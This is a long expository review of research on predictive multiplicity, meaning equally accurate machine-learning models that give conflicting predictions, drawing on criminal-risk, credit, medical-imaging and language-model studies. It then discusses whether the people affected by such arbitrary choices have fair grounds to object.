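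A high score also doesn't prove that an applicant is outside the disputable region. If 99 models give her a 0.9 chance of repaying and one gives her 0.2, the average is 0.893 and her score can be as high as 0.39. She could still complain if the lender used the one model that declines her. The score is better suited to predicting whether another group of models would give the same average answer.

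The tests covered film reviews (SST-2), pairs of sentences that may be paraphrases (MRPC), and two tables of personal data (Adult and Bank Marketing). For each combination of data set and model type, Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned a large pool of language models and kept 100 whose error was within three percentage points of the lowest. On the paraphrase data, groups of about ten models flagged nearly the same share of cases as all 100 and missed a similar share of errors.

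Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, try to predict disagreement from a single model. An image model turns each picture into a list of numbers, and pictures with similar lists are neighbours. For each picture, Ma and colleagues found the 50 nearest neighbours in one model and measured how many were also among the 50 nearest in three others. They trained a small network to predict this overlap from the first model's numbers alone. On ImageNet, they tried six different models as the first, and the correlation between predicted and actual overlap ranged from 0.70 to 0.77.

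This suggests that disagreement follows patterns that are partly visible in a single model, which would make screening much less work. But two models can pick different neighbours for a picture and still give it the same label, and the models in this experiment were not classifiers that were equally accurate on a validation set. A lender could use such a predictor to decide which applicants to examine first, but would still need a second model to prove a disagreement.

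### Data built to be different

Random new cases mostly resemble the old ones, so researchers use stress tests to see how models behave elsewhere. These are data chosen or altered to differ from the training data in a particular way. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses stress tests to study underspecification. A training process is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data similar to the training data.

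One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a daily rate of *β* − 1/*D*, where *β* is the transmission rate and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. If that rate is 0.2, *β* could be 0.3 with *D* at 10 days, or 0.7 with *D* at 2 days. Both pairs of values fit the early data equally well, but infections peak at about 30% of the population with the first pair and less than 5% with the second. An arbitrary choice, such as the value of *D* at which the fitting starts, determines the forecast.

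D'Amour and colleagues found similar behaviour in image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of the ResNet-50 network on ImageNet, varying only the random seed. Average accuracy on the ordinary test images was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. With 50,000 images, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of at most about 0.2 points, so some copies really were better than others with pixelated images. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images didn't reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

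This spread arose because the training data did not determine how to handle pixelation, so each training run produced a network that handled it differently. If the networks had failed only because pixelated images differ from the training images, identically trained copies should have failed in much the same way.

They also found that two copies disagreed, on average, on 16% of ordinary ImageNet images and 51% of images from ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. ObjectNet has fewer classes, and on ImageNet images from those classes alone, the copies disagreed 24.5% of the time. Much of the increase probably reflects the higher error rate. The copies got 24% of ordinary images wrong and 74% of ObjectNet images, so disagreement was about two thirds of the error rate in both cases.

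The same study included ten models that detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Their performance varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data, and this was unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.007). Two of the models gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but the reliability of their probabilities clearly differed for the new type. A similar test on photographs of skin conditions was less conclusive. Accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but this looked like more than sampling noise for only one of them.

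### A hundred language models with one score

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found an even larger separation in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the training examples. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test examples.

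McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentence pairs designed to catch models that assume a second sentence follows from the first whenever the first contains all its words. For example, "The lawyer visited the doctor" doesn't follow from "The doctor visited the lawyer", even though both use the same words. On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, so the best and worst copies must have disagreed about at least 66% of them. On another kind of sentence in the same test, accuracy ranged from 4% to 76%.

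Some of the disagreement was already visible on the ordinary examples, because the copies scored below 100% on them. Two copies agreed on 93.1% of these examples on average, but on 28% of them at least one copy was right and another wrong. The specially designed examples showed that some of this variation came from a basic difference in how the copies handled word order.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on the same 100 copies. The copies that used sentence structure and those that relied on the shortcut were in separate "basins", groups of low-error weights with higher error between them. A search that makes only small changes to one trained network might stay inside its basin and never find the other kind of model. Independent training runs have a better chance of reaching both.

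ResNet-50 and BERT are old and small by 2026 standards, so their exact figures don't carry over to current systems, but the problem remains. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) studies chest X-ray and mammogram classifiers that perform similarly in validation but fail in different ways elsewhere. It uses a generative model to alter images as if they came from another type of scanner or a patient of the other sex, while largely preserving the anatomy. Across three network designs, results on these images matched the direction and relative size of real performance changes much better than results on standard distortions did. A hospital could therefore look for differences between classifiers before it has any images from the new setting.

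How well one test set can substitute for another depends on the data. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compared networks by certified robustness, which requires a proof that small changes to an image cannot change the answer. For handwritten digits, the networks that did well on one test set also did well on a second, with correlations of at least 96.6%. For images of frost on Mars, the lowest correlation was 31.1%.

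Random seeds also affect the behaviour of language models after fine-tuning. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the score on a test of harmful replies was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed, though randomness in generating the replies contributed to the gap. The models weren't selected for equal accuracy, so this is weaker evidence about ties than the BERT results.

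Variation between seeds also makes it harder to establish that one model is better than another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) used simulations to show that, in medical imaging, this variation raises the amount of evidence needed for such a claim. A developer who accounts for this will treat more models as tied, so the disputable region will either grow or stay the same.

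Stress tests can prove that equally accurate models disagree about certain inputs, but they don't show what share of the population the models disagree about. A lender, for example, might never receive an application like the altered ones used in the test.

### When every model makes the same mistake

All these methods compare models with each other, so they cannot find an error that every model makes. Suppose applicants earning 60 thousand in a seasonal trade usually default. Every perfect threshold approves them. Declining them requires a threshold above 60, which misclassifies the people at 50 and 55 and lowers the score to 80%. An exact search for a rival would therefore correctly prove that these applicants are outside the disputable region, even though approving them is usually a mistake.

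The 100 BERT models show how common such errors can be. All of them mislabelled the same 526 of the 9,815 ordinary examples (5.4%), about a third of a typical model's errors. Some of these may be errors in the data set, since McCoy and colleagues found examples whose official label was doubtful. Passive sentences provide clearer evidence. No model got more than 4% right on questions such as whether "The senators helped the managers" follows from "The senators were helped by the managers". If all 100 models had been run on thousands of unlabelled passives, they would have agreed almost completely.

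A more flexible family of models can reveal some of these errors. If the lender's models could also use the applicant's trade, some perfect ones would decline the seasonal workers. But the models would then also disagree about many people whom the thresholds already classify correctly, and the disagreement alone wouldn't show which answers were wrong.

The lender therefore needs some labels for people about whom its models agree. If the models share an error that affects 1% of the population, a random sample of about 300 labelled cases has a 95% chance of including at least one example. Methods from learning theory that collect labels only where classifiers disagree would never collect one for anyone affected by such an error.

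## How much disagreement real pipelines and systems show

Estimates of the share of people who get conflicting predictions range from about 1% to more than 90%. Some researchers searched for rival models, others collected existing models, and one team developed possible replacements for a risk tool that Catalan prisons use.

### Rival models for COMPAS

Marx and colleagues produced the best-known figures with an exact search over linear classifiers. On the COMPAS rearrest data, the most accurate classifier misclassified 32.7% of people. A rival with an error rate less than one percentage point higher changed the prediction for 17% of people, and 44% could get a different prediction from at least one rival within one point of the best. The same rival changed 15% of predictions for people outside the training data.

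The error rates and the 17% together imply that this rival shared about three quarters of the best classifier's mistakes.

One person's prediction can change with almost no loss of accuracy. Marx and colleagues found a classifier that predicted no rearrest for a person whom the best classifier predicted would be rearrested. The two classifiers' error rates matched to one decimal place on both the training and the test data. The second classifier gave a lot of weight to being 25 or younger, which had almost no weight in the best one.

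Across eight sets of US criminal justice records, including COMPAS, between 4% and 53% of people could get a conflicting prediction at the same tolerance. The share can differ by race. In predictions of rearrest for a violent crime, it was 72.9% among Black people and 37.2% among white people.

A court that adds a second requirement to choose among equally accurate classifiers may still be left with many. Marx and colleagues compared such classifiers on COMPAS by the gap in accuracy between Black people and everyone else, and found 102 within one percentage point of the smallest gap.

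### Which people the disagreement affects

*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) extended this kind of search to models that estimate a risk instead of answering yes or no. Two estimates conflict if they differ by at least a chosen amount, such as 20 percentage points. Comparing risk estimates can reveal disagreement that yes-or-no answers hide. In one example, two models classify everyone identically, but one estimates a person's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40%.

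Watson-Daniels and colleagues used artificial data to find out who gets conflicting estimates. When they spread the two classes out so that they overlapped more, the share of people affected rose from 1% to 21%. Unusual people were much more vulnerable close to the decision boundary than far from it. In data with a majority and a minority that followed different patterns, the minority had more conflicts, and the difference was large when the majority outnumbered the minority ten to one. A model's estimates for a small group can vary widely without much loss of overall accuracy.

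They then studied seven real data sets. The table gives results for three of them, with a 20-point threshold for a conflict and a 1% loss tolerance.

| Task | People with a conflicting estimate from some rival | Most people any single rival affects |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (mammography) | 35.3% | 3.6% |
| Sleep apnea | 95.8% | 1.2% |
| Rearrest (COMPAS) | 51.4% | 5.4% |

The apnea figures show the pattern from the earlier example with 10,000 types of people in real data. Replacing a clinic's model with any one rival would substantially change the predicted risk for at most 1.2% of patients, but nearly every patient has a substantially different predicted risk under at least one rival.

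Results on the real data largely matched those on the artificial data. Among people whose records had more than 20 duplicates, fewer than 10% got conflicting estimates. Conflicts were common when the original estimate was near 50%, and on the mammography data everyone with an estimate between 45% and 55% got conflicting estimates. On Adult and Bank Marketing, where positive cases are rare, the conflicts often involved those cases.

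On COMPAS, 98% of Hispanic people had conflicting estimates, compared with 49% of white people and 39% of Black people. Hispanic people are a small minority in these data, which fits the experiment with artificial groups. But Marx and colleagues found that Black people were more affected than white people, so neither result shows which group is most affected in general. The classifiers in the two studies predicted different outcomes, and the studies defined a conflict differently.

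The amount of disagreement also depends on how performance is measured. Watson-Daniels and colleagues compared rival models with nearly the best loss and rival models with nearly the best AUC, which measures how well a model ranks people from low to high risk. Of the three tasks, apnea had the most variation when rivals were selected by loss, but mammography had the most when they were selected by AUC. A clinic that cares about ranking could therefore misjudge the disagreement if it selects rivals by loss.

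### Models from a public repository

Developers don't normally search for the model that disagrees most with their own, so these figures may exceed what they see in practice. *Cross-model Fairness* instead uses models from OpenML, a public repository of machine-learning experiments. For each of three data sets, Sokol and colleagues chose the best-performing method there and collected its runs: 442 for Credit Approval, 102,306 for German Credit and 411 for Adult, where the task is to predict from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000.

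Each run had split the data into ten parts and trained ten models, each tested on a different part and trained on the other nine. Sokol and colleagues took the models that shared a test part, grouped them by accuracy, and measured ambiguity within each group.

Accuracy can take only a few values when there are few test cases. Credit Approval had 69 test cases, and its runs fell into 12 groups. German Credit had 100, and its runs fell into 26. Adult had 4,885, so one more correct answer raised accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points, and many runs with almost the same accuracy ended up in different groups. Sokol and colleagues also tried rounding the accuracies.

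| Grouping of accuracy on Adult | Groups | Average runs per group | Range of ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 185 | about 2 | 0–25% |
| Rounded to 0.1 percentage points | 57 | about 7 | 0–35% |
| Rounded to 1 percentage point | 9 | about 46 | 0–50% |

Rounding loosens the definition of a tie and also puts more models in each group. Either change can raise ambiguity, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Group size matters because when only two runs tie exactly, an applicant's decision from one run can be compared with only one other.

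Across the three data sets, ambiguity peaked at 40% to 90%. It rose sharply in groups below the most accurate one, so the peaks come from models a developer would probably reject. On German Credit, the groups also contained nearly 4,000 runs on average, which gave many chances for a conflict.

The top groups are more relevant to someone choosing a model. The 25 runs in the top 16 exact groups for Adult gave conflicting predictions for 586 of the 4,885 people, or 12%. On Credit Approval, one group of 36 models with 93% accuracy produced 12 different sets of predictions. Within a group, a developer could often swap one model for another without changing any predictions, but some swaps changed many.

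In the most accurate groups for Credit Approval and German Credit, all the models agreed on every test case. If Sokol and colleagues had chosen the models before looking at the test cases, full agreement on 69 cases would show, with 95% confidence, that the models disagreed on less than roughly 4% of the population, or 3% with 100 cases.

Even those modest limits don't apply here, because the models in the top group were selected for their accuracy on the same cases. Models that get nearly all of those cases right must agree about nearly all of them, so full agreement in a top group is weak evidence that the models would agree about new applicants.

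### A risk tool in Catalan prisons

RisCanvi is a risk assessment tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. It uses 43 facts about an inmate, such as age at first offence and level of education, to rate the risk of reoffending as low, medium or high. Prison staff consider the result in their evaluations, which inform decisions about parole and conditions of imprisonment.

In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) developed possible replacement models. They assembled records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019 and wrote a program that applies the legal rules for deciding whether someone reoffended and returned to prison within five years. They trained the models on releases before 2019 and tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019.

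Each model adds up whole-number points and compares the total with a cutoff. Singh and Castillo required that a worse value on any of the 43 facts never lower the score, so progress in rehabilitation can't count against an inmate. They then searched for models with similar error rates across groups defined by age, sex and nationality. Ten searches, each with a tolerance of one percentage point, produced 78 models in total.

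All 78 models agreed about nearly 70% of the test cases, and average self-consistency, the chance that two random models agree about a case, was 91%. Two random models therefore agreed about 70% of the time on the remaining cases, as they would if just under a fifth of the models dissented. Most of the disagreement concerned people whose scores were close to the cutoff. The models made similar predictions even though they gave very different weights to the same facts.

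### How low self-consistency could have been

Singh and Castillo also proved how low average self-consistency can be, given the models' error rates. Suppose four models each misclassify three of ten people. If all four are wrong about the same three, they never disagree and self-consistency is 100%.

Disagreement is greatest when the mistakes are spread as evenly as possible. Eight people then get one wrong prediction each, and the other two get two each. Four models form six pairs. Three pairs disagree about a person with one wrong prediction, and four disagree about a person with two. Across the ten people, the models disagree in 8 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 32 of 60 comparisons, so self-consistency is 28/60, or 47%.

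For *K* models, let *μ* be the average number that are wrong about a person and *δ* the fractional part of *μ*. The general formula is

lowest average self-consistency = 1 − ( *μ*(*K* − *μ*) − *δ*(1 − *δ*) ) / ( *K*(*K* − 1)/2 )

In the example, *K* is 4, *μ* is 1.2 and *δ* is 0.2, which again gives 47%. For 78 models that each misclassify 35% of people, roughly the test error of a typical scoring model in the study, the minimum agreement is 54%. The observed agreement of 91% is far higher, so the models must share many of their mistakes.

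That comparison is less impressive than it looks. If two models are each wrong about 35% of people and their mistakes are independent, they agree 0.65² + 0.35² = 54.5% of the time, almost exactly the minimum for 78 models. Models that learn from the same records are unlikely to make independent mistakes, especially if some people are harder to predict than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) makes a related point about studies claiming that language models agree too much. The excess agreement can virtually disappear when the analyst changes the baseline for independence or the selection of models and questions.

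Singh and Castillo also drew random subsets of 5 to 25 models from their pool and found that self-consistency was similar at every size. This was bound to happen, because pairs in a random subset agree, on average, as much as pairs in the whole pool. The check therefore doesn't show how much models outside the pool would disagree.

### Giving each inmate the lowest score

Singh and Castillo propose giving each inmate the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models produces. An inmate then counts as high risk only if every model gives a high-risk score. The table compares this policy on the 2019 releases with the current tool, a single scoring model, and CatBoost. CatBoost combines many decision trees, and an outside audit had recommended it for RisCanvi.

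| Method | Accuracy | Did not reoffend but rated high risk | Reoffended but rated low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current RisCanvi | 71.5% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| CatBoost | 63.6% | 46.6% | 12.1% |
| Single scoring model | 64.6% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Lowest-risk policy | 71.2% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

The current tool's accuracy is misleading because only 29% of the people released in 2019 reoffended, so rating everyone low risk would have been right 71% of the time. Among the 1,881 people, the lowest-risk policy wrongly rated about 200 fewer as high risk than a single scoring model did, but it missed about 80 more who reoffended. The largest gap between groups in false alarm rates fell from 2.5 percentage points to 0.5.

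Singh and Castillo give two reasons why the policy improves accuracy. Most people don't reoffend, so a low rating is usually right in doubtful cases. The training data also contained too many reoffenders. People released from 2015 to 2018 had been out for less than five years when the test year began, so only those who had already reoffended could get a label. Reoffenders made up about 55% of the training cases, and models trained on this data tended to overestimate risk in 2019.

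This second reason makes it hard to credit the gain to resolving disagreement. Taking the lowest of 78 scores reduces everyone's estimated risk, which would help any set of models that overestimates risk. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for people who did and did not reoffend, was 70.6%, only slightly higher than the 70.0% for a single scoring model. The policy had better balanced accuracy than averaging the models, picking one at random or using the highest score. But Singh and Castillo don't compare it with a single model with a higher cutoff, which might produce a similar result more simply.

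Singh and Castillo also defend the policy by appeal to the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Each score still comes from one simple model that staff can read, although the model may differ between inmates. They acknowledge the policy's downside for public safety. They tested only predictions, so it is unclear how staff would use the new scores or whether staff would make better decisions.

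### Language models as classifiers

In *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2024) turned each row of tables such as German Credit and Adult into text, then fine-tuned language models on small labelled samples to classify the people described. Fine-tuned models with similar accuracy gave conflicting predictions for the same person.

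Researchers fine-tuned several copies of a language model on artificial data with two inputs, changing only the random seed, to see where the copies disagreed. Small patches of unexpected answers appeared even in areas where a model should have been confident. These patches were in different places for each copy, so a confident prediction from one copy doesn't guarantee that the others agree. In the RisCanvi study, by contrast, staff could find most disputed cases by looking near the cutoff.

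In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee and colleagues used their consistency score to decide which paraphrase judgements a person should review. With one fine-tuned copy of BERT, about 40% of mistakes went unreviewed, compared with about 25% when they averaged three copies and about 15% when they averaged all 100. These percentages are shares of the mistakes, so they don't show what share of cases was in dispute.

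*Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) compared classifiers that detect toxic text and found that they often disagreed even about examples on which human annotators were unanimous. A platform could therefore remove a post that every human reviewer would have kept, because it arbitrarily chose one model over another. Disagreement was also more common for texts about some social groups than for others.

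Other language models classify by following written instructions, without fine-tuning for the task. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) tested one such model as a judge of answers to 500 prompts, using eight versions of its instructions. The model gave the same verdict in every run for only 26.4% of prompts. For another 46.4%, no verdict had a clear majority, though this share ranged from 33.6% to 54.4% depending on the definition of a majority.

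*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) found much more agreement when different language models scored the same free-text answers. Two alternative classifiers matched GPT-4o-mini on the direction of the score in 96.8% to 98.7% of the cases compared. They matched its exact score in only 48% to 84% of cases, depending on which model had written the answers. The choice of classifier would therefore affect people more often in a system that uses the exact score than in one that uses only the direction.

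Neither of these 2026 studies selected classifiers or instructions for equal accuracy. Some of the disagreement may come from worse models or worse instructions, so the results don't measure disputable regions directly.

### Why the estimates differ

The rule for deciding which models are tied has a large effect. Lockfisch and colleagues treated medical image classifiers as tied if a statistical test could not distinguish their accuracy from that of the best one. In their main experiment, the test distinguished only two of the 1,000 copies from the best. On the small breast ultrasound data set, copies whose accuracies differed by up to 16 percentage points still counted as tied.

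The share of patients with conflicting diagnoses ranged from 1.2% for one network on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound. The 50% is partly due to the small data set, which makes it hard to tell which copy is better. A hospital with more labelled scans might be able to reject some of those copies, which would reduce the disagreement without any new training.

The search method affects how much disagreement is found, even on the same data. On COMPAS, the pool of 1,100 penalised linear models gave a discrepancy of 7%, less than half of what exact search found.

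This complicates the comparison between COMPAS and RisCanvi. Singh and Castillo suggest that their models agreed more than those in earlier COMPAS studies partly because they had to meet extra requirements on scoring and group error rates. This is plausible, since such requirements can only remove models from a fixed equal-score set. But the 78 sampled models disagreed about 30% of people in Catalonia, while the 1,100 models sampled for COMPAS disagreed about only 10%. The higher COMPAS figure of 44% came from exact search, which nobody has yet applied to the RisCanvi data. Singh and Castillo note that each inmate would need a separate check to find out whether some acceptable model would change their prediction.

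Some of the remaining variation comes from what counts as a conflict. Frohnapfel and colleagues propose an alternative to ordinary ambiguity that counts only people for whom the share of disagreeing models reaches a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold excludes people for whom only one unusual model disagrees and leaves those on whom the models are closely divided.

The tasks also differ in difficulty. Classifiers for blood cells make far fewer mistakes than those for COMPAS, so they can disagree on only a smaller share of cases.

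All these studies count people or cases with existing records, so none measures the parts of the disputable region that contain nobody in the data. The RisCanvi study comes closest to measuring disagreement about new people, because the 2019 releases were not used to select the 78 models. Its 30% figure is a reasonable estimate for later inmates who resemble those released in 2019, but a prison with a different population would have to compare the models on its own inmates.

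## What a person inside a disputable region can object to

The 78 replacement models for RisCanvi disagreed about roughly 30% of the people released from Catalan prisons in 2019. Whether choosing one such model over another wrongs any of those people is an ethical and legal question, and the answer depends partly on what they are asking for.

### The applicant's argument

Suppose the lender uses a threshold of 49 thousand and declines an applicant who earns 46. A threshold of 43 would have approved her and scores just as well on the ten validation cases. The argument that *Cross-model Fairness* offers someone in her position has three premises:

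1. The validation data don't show which of the two thresholds is right about people like her.
2. A threshold of 43 met the same standard as the lender's and would have approved her.
3. The lender had no reason for choosing 49 over 43 that concerns her.

She concludes that she should get the loan.

The data give some information about her, because they place the boundary somewhere between 42 and 50. If every position in that range were equally likely, she would have a 50% chance of being above the boundary, and someone earning 49.5 would have a 94% chance. But we can't tell from the ten labels whether every position is equally likely, and both thresholds fit them perfectly.

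The second premise is a matter of fact, and she can prove it by producing the rival model. The lender can rebut the third most easily. If the lender chose 49 because a default costs more than a lost customer, it has a reason that applies to everyone near the boundary, including her. Sokol and colleagues accept this, since they object to choices made without any well-defined criterion beyond performance.

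Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. The data support approval no better than refusal, so she has shown only that the lender cannot justify its choice by accuracy. To argue that she should get the loan, she needs a fourth premise, that doubt should count in her favour.

### When nobody is in the region yet

Perfect thresholds always agree about everyone in the validation set, whatever the size of the disputable region, so the lender can't answer a complaint by pointing to that agreement. The complaint arises when someone later applies with an income inside the region. If the lender validates its model in January and she applies in March, she has a complaint that nobody had in January, even though the thresholds haven't changed.

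If the lender also checks its models on random new applicants and finds no disagreement, it can expect few complaints. But an applicant on whom the models do disagree has just as strong a case.

Sokol and colleagues also hold that the fairness of a model depends on its equally accurate rivals, even if the developer doesn't know they exist. A lender that trained a single model would therefore face the same claim as one that trained a hundred. They admit this is a strong requirement, but defend it by arguing that people have little power compared with the organisations that collect their data and build the models. Black and colleagues point out that a rival may exist in theory but be impractical to find. A weaker requirement would hold the lender responsible only for rivals it could have found with reasonable effort.

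To prove her claim, an applicant would have to build a model from the same family that scores as well as the lender's model and approves her. She would need the training data and a description of the family, which the lender may regard as trade secrets. The lender could keep its validation labels private and score her model itself, as the organisers of machine-learning competitions do. Few applicants could manage this alone, so Sokol and colleagues suggest collective action or an oversight body with full access. They expect such challenges to improve models, because developers can reduce successful claims by collecting more representative validation data.

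### Blackstone's ratio

Sokol and colleagues support the fourth premise with two principles from criminal law, the presumption of innocence and the English jurist William Blackstone's maxim: "It is better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffers." They argue that a person should get the most favourable treatment when there is no convincing evidence or no unanimous vote.

Read literally, the maxim compares the harm of two mistakes. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as freeing a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. By this standard, the lowest-risk policy that Singh and Castillo tested on the Catalan data was better than a single scoring model. It missed about 80 more people who reoffended but wrongly rated about 200 fewer people as high risk.

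Blackstone's ratio also limits how many guilty people a policy may free to spare one innocent person. If the right limit is ten, a policy that frees twenty goes too far. A rule of giving people "the most favourable treatment" has no such limit, so the ratio supports it only when the number of extra mistakes is tolerable.

The comparison is loose even within criminal justice. Someone who seeks parole already has a conviction, and her future conduct can't be proved the way her past conduct can. The analogy holds only for the seriousness of keeping someone in prison when an equally good model would have supported her release.

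The argument is weaker still for credit. A defendant keeps her liberty unless the state proves its case, but a loan applicant doesn't have the money yet, and a private lender usually has no duty to give it to her. The lender can also lose more from a default than it earns from a repaid loan. If it earns 1,000 when a borrower repays and loses 5,000 when she defaults, it breaks even when the chance of repayment is 5/6, or about 83%. A lender that considers only its own money will therefore count doubt against the applicant.

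Including the applicant's interests changes the result. If a borrower who repays gains 4,000 from the loan, the combined gains and losses break even at a 50% chance of repayment. If default also costs the borrower 2,000, the break-even chance rises to 58%. Applicants arguably deserve some benefit of the doubt, but with costs like these, they deserve far less than a defendant does.

Hiring raises a further problem because giving one candidate a job denies it to another, whereas acquitting one defendant takes nothing from the next. The argument is also stronger against a public agency than against a private firm because, as Black and colleagues note, governments have a special legal burden to decide consistently. Sokol and colleagues themselves say that defining a model family precisely and searching it for disagreement may be worth the effort only when the stakes are high.

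### One favourable model against ninety-nine

Sokol and colleagues compare equally accurate models to jurors. They think a single favourable model could be enough to set a precedent, but that the size of the majority and the reasons for each model's answer may also matter. If 99 of 100 models decline an applicant, for example, it seems odd to let the remaining one decide.

A jury has a fixed size, but a developer can keep training models. If 1% of the models that training can produce would approve the applicant, a random sample of 12 has an 11% chance of including at least one of them, and a random sample of 500 has a 99% chance. If one favourable model were enough, her success would depend mainly on how many models someone trained.

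A large majority of models can also be evidence about whether she deserves approval. Jordan found that neural networks from repeated training runs are roughly calibrated, so if 1% of runs approve a certain kind of applicant, about 1% of those applicants deserve approval. Where this holds, the lender has a good reason to decline her if 99 of 100 models would, but not if the models split evenly. The same argument supports an applicant's objection when 99 models would approve her and the lender happens to use the one that declines her.

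### A family that lets everyone claim

If a model family can label people in any way, everyone outside the validation set can find a model that is perfect on that set and approves them. If all their claims succeeded, the lender would have to approve them all. Sokol and colleagues acknowledge this possible attack and propose restricting the family to models that make sense for the task. A lender could require, for example, that a higher income never counts against an applicant, or limit the depth of its decision trees. The applicant would then need a rival model that a sensible lender might have used, which excludes one with an exception for her exact record.

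This reply gives a lot of power to whoever defines the family. The lender could defeat every claim by announcing after a refusal that it had only considered a threshold of 49. A restriction is a fair answer to her only if the lender adopted it before the refusal and can give a reason for it related to lending.

### Too few places

Suppose an employer can interview ten people. Two equally accurate models each select ten, and eight names appear on both lists. Each of the other four people can point to a model that would have invited her, but the employer has only two places left.

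*Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* argues that choosing one of two equally accurate classifiers can be unfair to the people favoured by the other. It proposes choosing between the classifiers at random, so that most people they disagree about have some chance of a good outcome. If the employer tosses a coin to choose between its two lists, each of the four has a 50% chance of an interview, and the employer still interviews exactly ten people.

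Perry and Zarsky, whom Black and colleagues cite, defend random selection for scarce goods that cannot be divided, such as public housing for equally needy applicants. They add that the decision to use chance must itself be supported by reasons. A person inside a disputable region who is seeking such a good can therefore reasonably ask for a fair chance at it, but she cannot insist on receiving it.

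### Every rule needs a cut-off

Under any yes-or-no rule, someone who just misses the boundary would have succeeded if it were slightly different. A voting age of 18 excludes people who are a day too young, but few of them would say the rule wrongs them. The legislature knew it was drawing a line, had reasons for putting it roughly there, and published it in advance. A lender that announced a threshold of 49 and explained why could defend its decision to the applicant earning 46 in much the same way.

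This defence works less well when the models use different information. Of the two greedy trees in the earlier example, one approves people with a job and no debts, and the other approves people with savings and no debts. The need for a cut-off explains why the lender must reject someone with slightly too little savings, but not why it should ask about savings instead of a job.

### No right to a particular model

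The legal scholar Pauline Kim argues that no one is entitled to have one model chosen over an equally accurate alternative. As Black and colleagues explain, Kim uses this to defend employers who switch to a model that disadvantages a protected group less. Someone who would have got the job under the old model cannot say the switch was unfair to her, because there was never a single correct model as a baseline.

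The same reasoning counts against the applicant earning 46, who has no right to a threshold of 43. Black and colleagues accept this but add that selecting a model for its accuracy doesn't force a particular prediction on anyone. They conclude that the lender owes her some other justification for declining her, since accuracy didn't require that decision.

### Is an arbitrary decision wrong?

That conclusion assumes that people are owed reasons. Black and colleagues contrast their view with that of the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman, who argue that an isolated arbitrary decision is not a moral wrong.

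Creel and Hellman take an "arbitrary" decision to be one made by a method that serves the lender's own aims badly. They reject two other meanings. The word can hardly mean that the decision follows no rule, because an algorithm is a rule. It could mean that the decision doesn't serve society or the applicant, but then the lender would need a duty to serve them, and breaking that duty would be wrong whether or not the decision was arbitrary. A lender with a poor model loses money, but this alone gives the people it declines no moral complaint, because nobody has a general duty to others to pursue her own aims efficiently.

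By this definition, choosing between tied models is hardly arbitrary, because the lender's threshold serves its aims as well as any other it could identify. Creel and Hellman allow that a lender may still wrong people who relied on criteria it announced and then ignored, and that refusing someone because of her race is wrong for reasons other than arbitrariness.

They reach a different conclusion when many lenders or employers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms that make the same mistakes because they were trained on the same data. A person whom the algorithm misjudges then cannot turn to another lender or employer. Being shut out of most jobs or most credit restricts her life so much that it needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule cannot provide one. Even a rule that serves the lenders' aims well may not be enough. How serious the wrong is depends on how many opportunities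 she loses and how important they are.

An applicant in a disputable region is more likely to be declined by every lender if the lenders all use the same model. Suppose 30% of equally accurate models would approve her, and she applies to ten lenders. If each lender picks its model independently, the chance that all ten decline her is 0.7^10, or 2.8%. If they all use the same model, it is 70%. Her chance of approval by any single lender is 30% in both cases. Black and colleagues also recognise that disagreement between models can protect people from being rejected everywhere, but they warn that firms may end up with the same model because they buy from the same vendor or rely on centralised credit scores.

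The same people don't always have both complaints. If every equally accurate model declines an applicant, she is outside the disputable region and can't point to one that would accept her, but every lender that uses one of those models will turn her down. If the models all make the same mistake about her, she has a serious complaint under Creel and Hellman's argument but none under the argument in *Cross-model Fairness*.

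### Credit scores and credit law

The legal scholars Citron and Pasquale cite a study of 500,000 files in which the three US credit bureaus gave 29% of people scores at least 50 points apart. They take this as a sign that many assessments are arbitrary. From Creel and Hellman's point of view, the differences have a benefit, because a bad score from one bureau doesn't necessarily shut a consumer out everywhere.

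Black and colleagues side with the legal scholars who want protection from arbitrary decisions even when a person has other options. They point to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act and Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which require lenders to give the main reasons for refusing credit. In their reading, these laws protect consumers from arbitrary decisions by private firms whether or not they could go to another lender.

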